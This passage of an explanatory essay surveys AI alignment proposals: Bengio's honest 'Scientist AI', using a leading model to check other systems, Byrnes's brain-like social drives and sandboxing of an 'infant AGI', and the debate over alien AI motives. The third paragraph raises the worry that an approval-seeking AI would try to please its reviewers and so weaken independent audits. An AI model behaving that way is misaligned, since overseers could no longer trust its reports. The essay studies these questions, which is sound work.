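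Scientist AI may be more acceptable to developers than STEM AI because it can answer questions about people and learn from what they write. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Bengio said that making a system honest "only requires changing the training objective and the way the data is processed". If he is right, a developer would give up much less than by excluding information about people altogether. But those two changes affect nearly everything a language model learns, and somebody would have to pay for training at a scale that could compete with the leading companies. Critics of the plan think it may arrive too late to matter. As a short-term measure, the 2025 paper proposed adapting an existing leading model to check other systems, and that model would have learned from human text in the usual way.

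### Making AI more like people

Some researchers now want the opposite of what Kumar and Garrabrant proposed. Byrnes revised his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* in January 2026. In its final post, he rates research projects out of five stars and gives all five to working out how the human brain produces social instincts, such as sympathy and the wish for approval. He hopes this will help developers build an AI that cares about people for some of the reasons that people care about each other. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* begins to apply the idea to AI.

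An AI with a drive like sympathy has to notice how others feel, and one that wants approval has to guess what they think of it. Such an AI would need very good models of humans, which would make an independent audit of its work less useful because it would want to please its reviewers. Byrnes would presumably accept this if the AI also cared about those reviewers. He gives three stars to a secure sandbox for an "infant AGI" whose motives are still forming. Chalmers also saw confinement as a measure for the early stages, and in both plans safety eventually depends on what the AI wants.

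People also disagree about how strange an AI can be before it becomes dangerous. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AI with motives quite unlike ours. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* criticises one of the book's central arguments and discusses the worry that such an AI would be too alien to be safe. An AI that had learned nothing from people would probably be even stranger. The worry about alien motives counts less against Yudkowsky's own principle of behaviorism than it might seem to, because he intended that principle for a limited AI that does one job and then stops, so that nobody has to rely on its having good motives. The worry is more serious for a general-purpose AI that works without supervision for long periods, because its users would have to trust it in situations that nobody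 had described to it.
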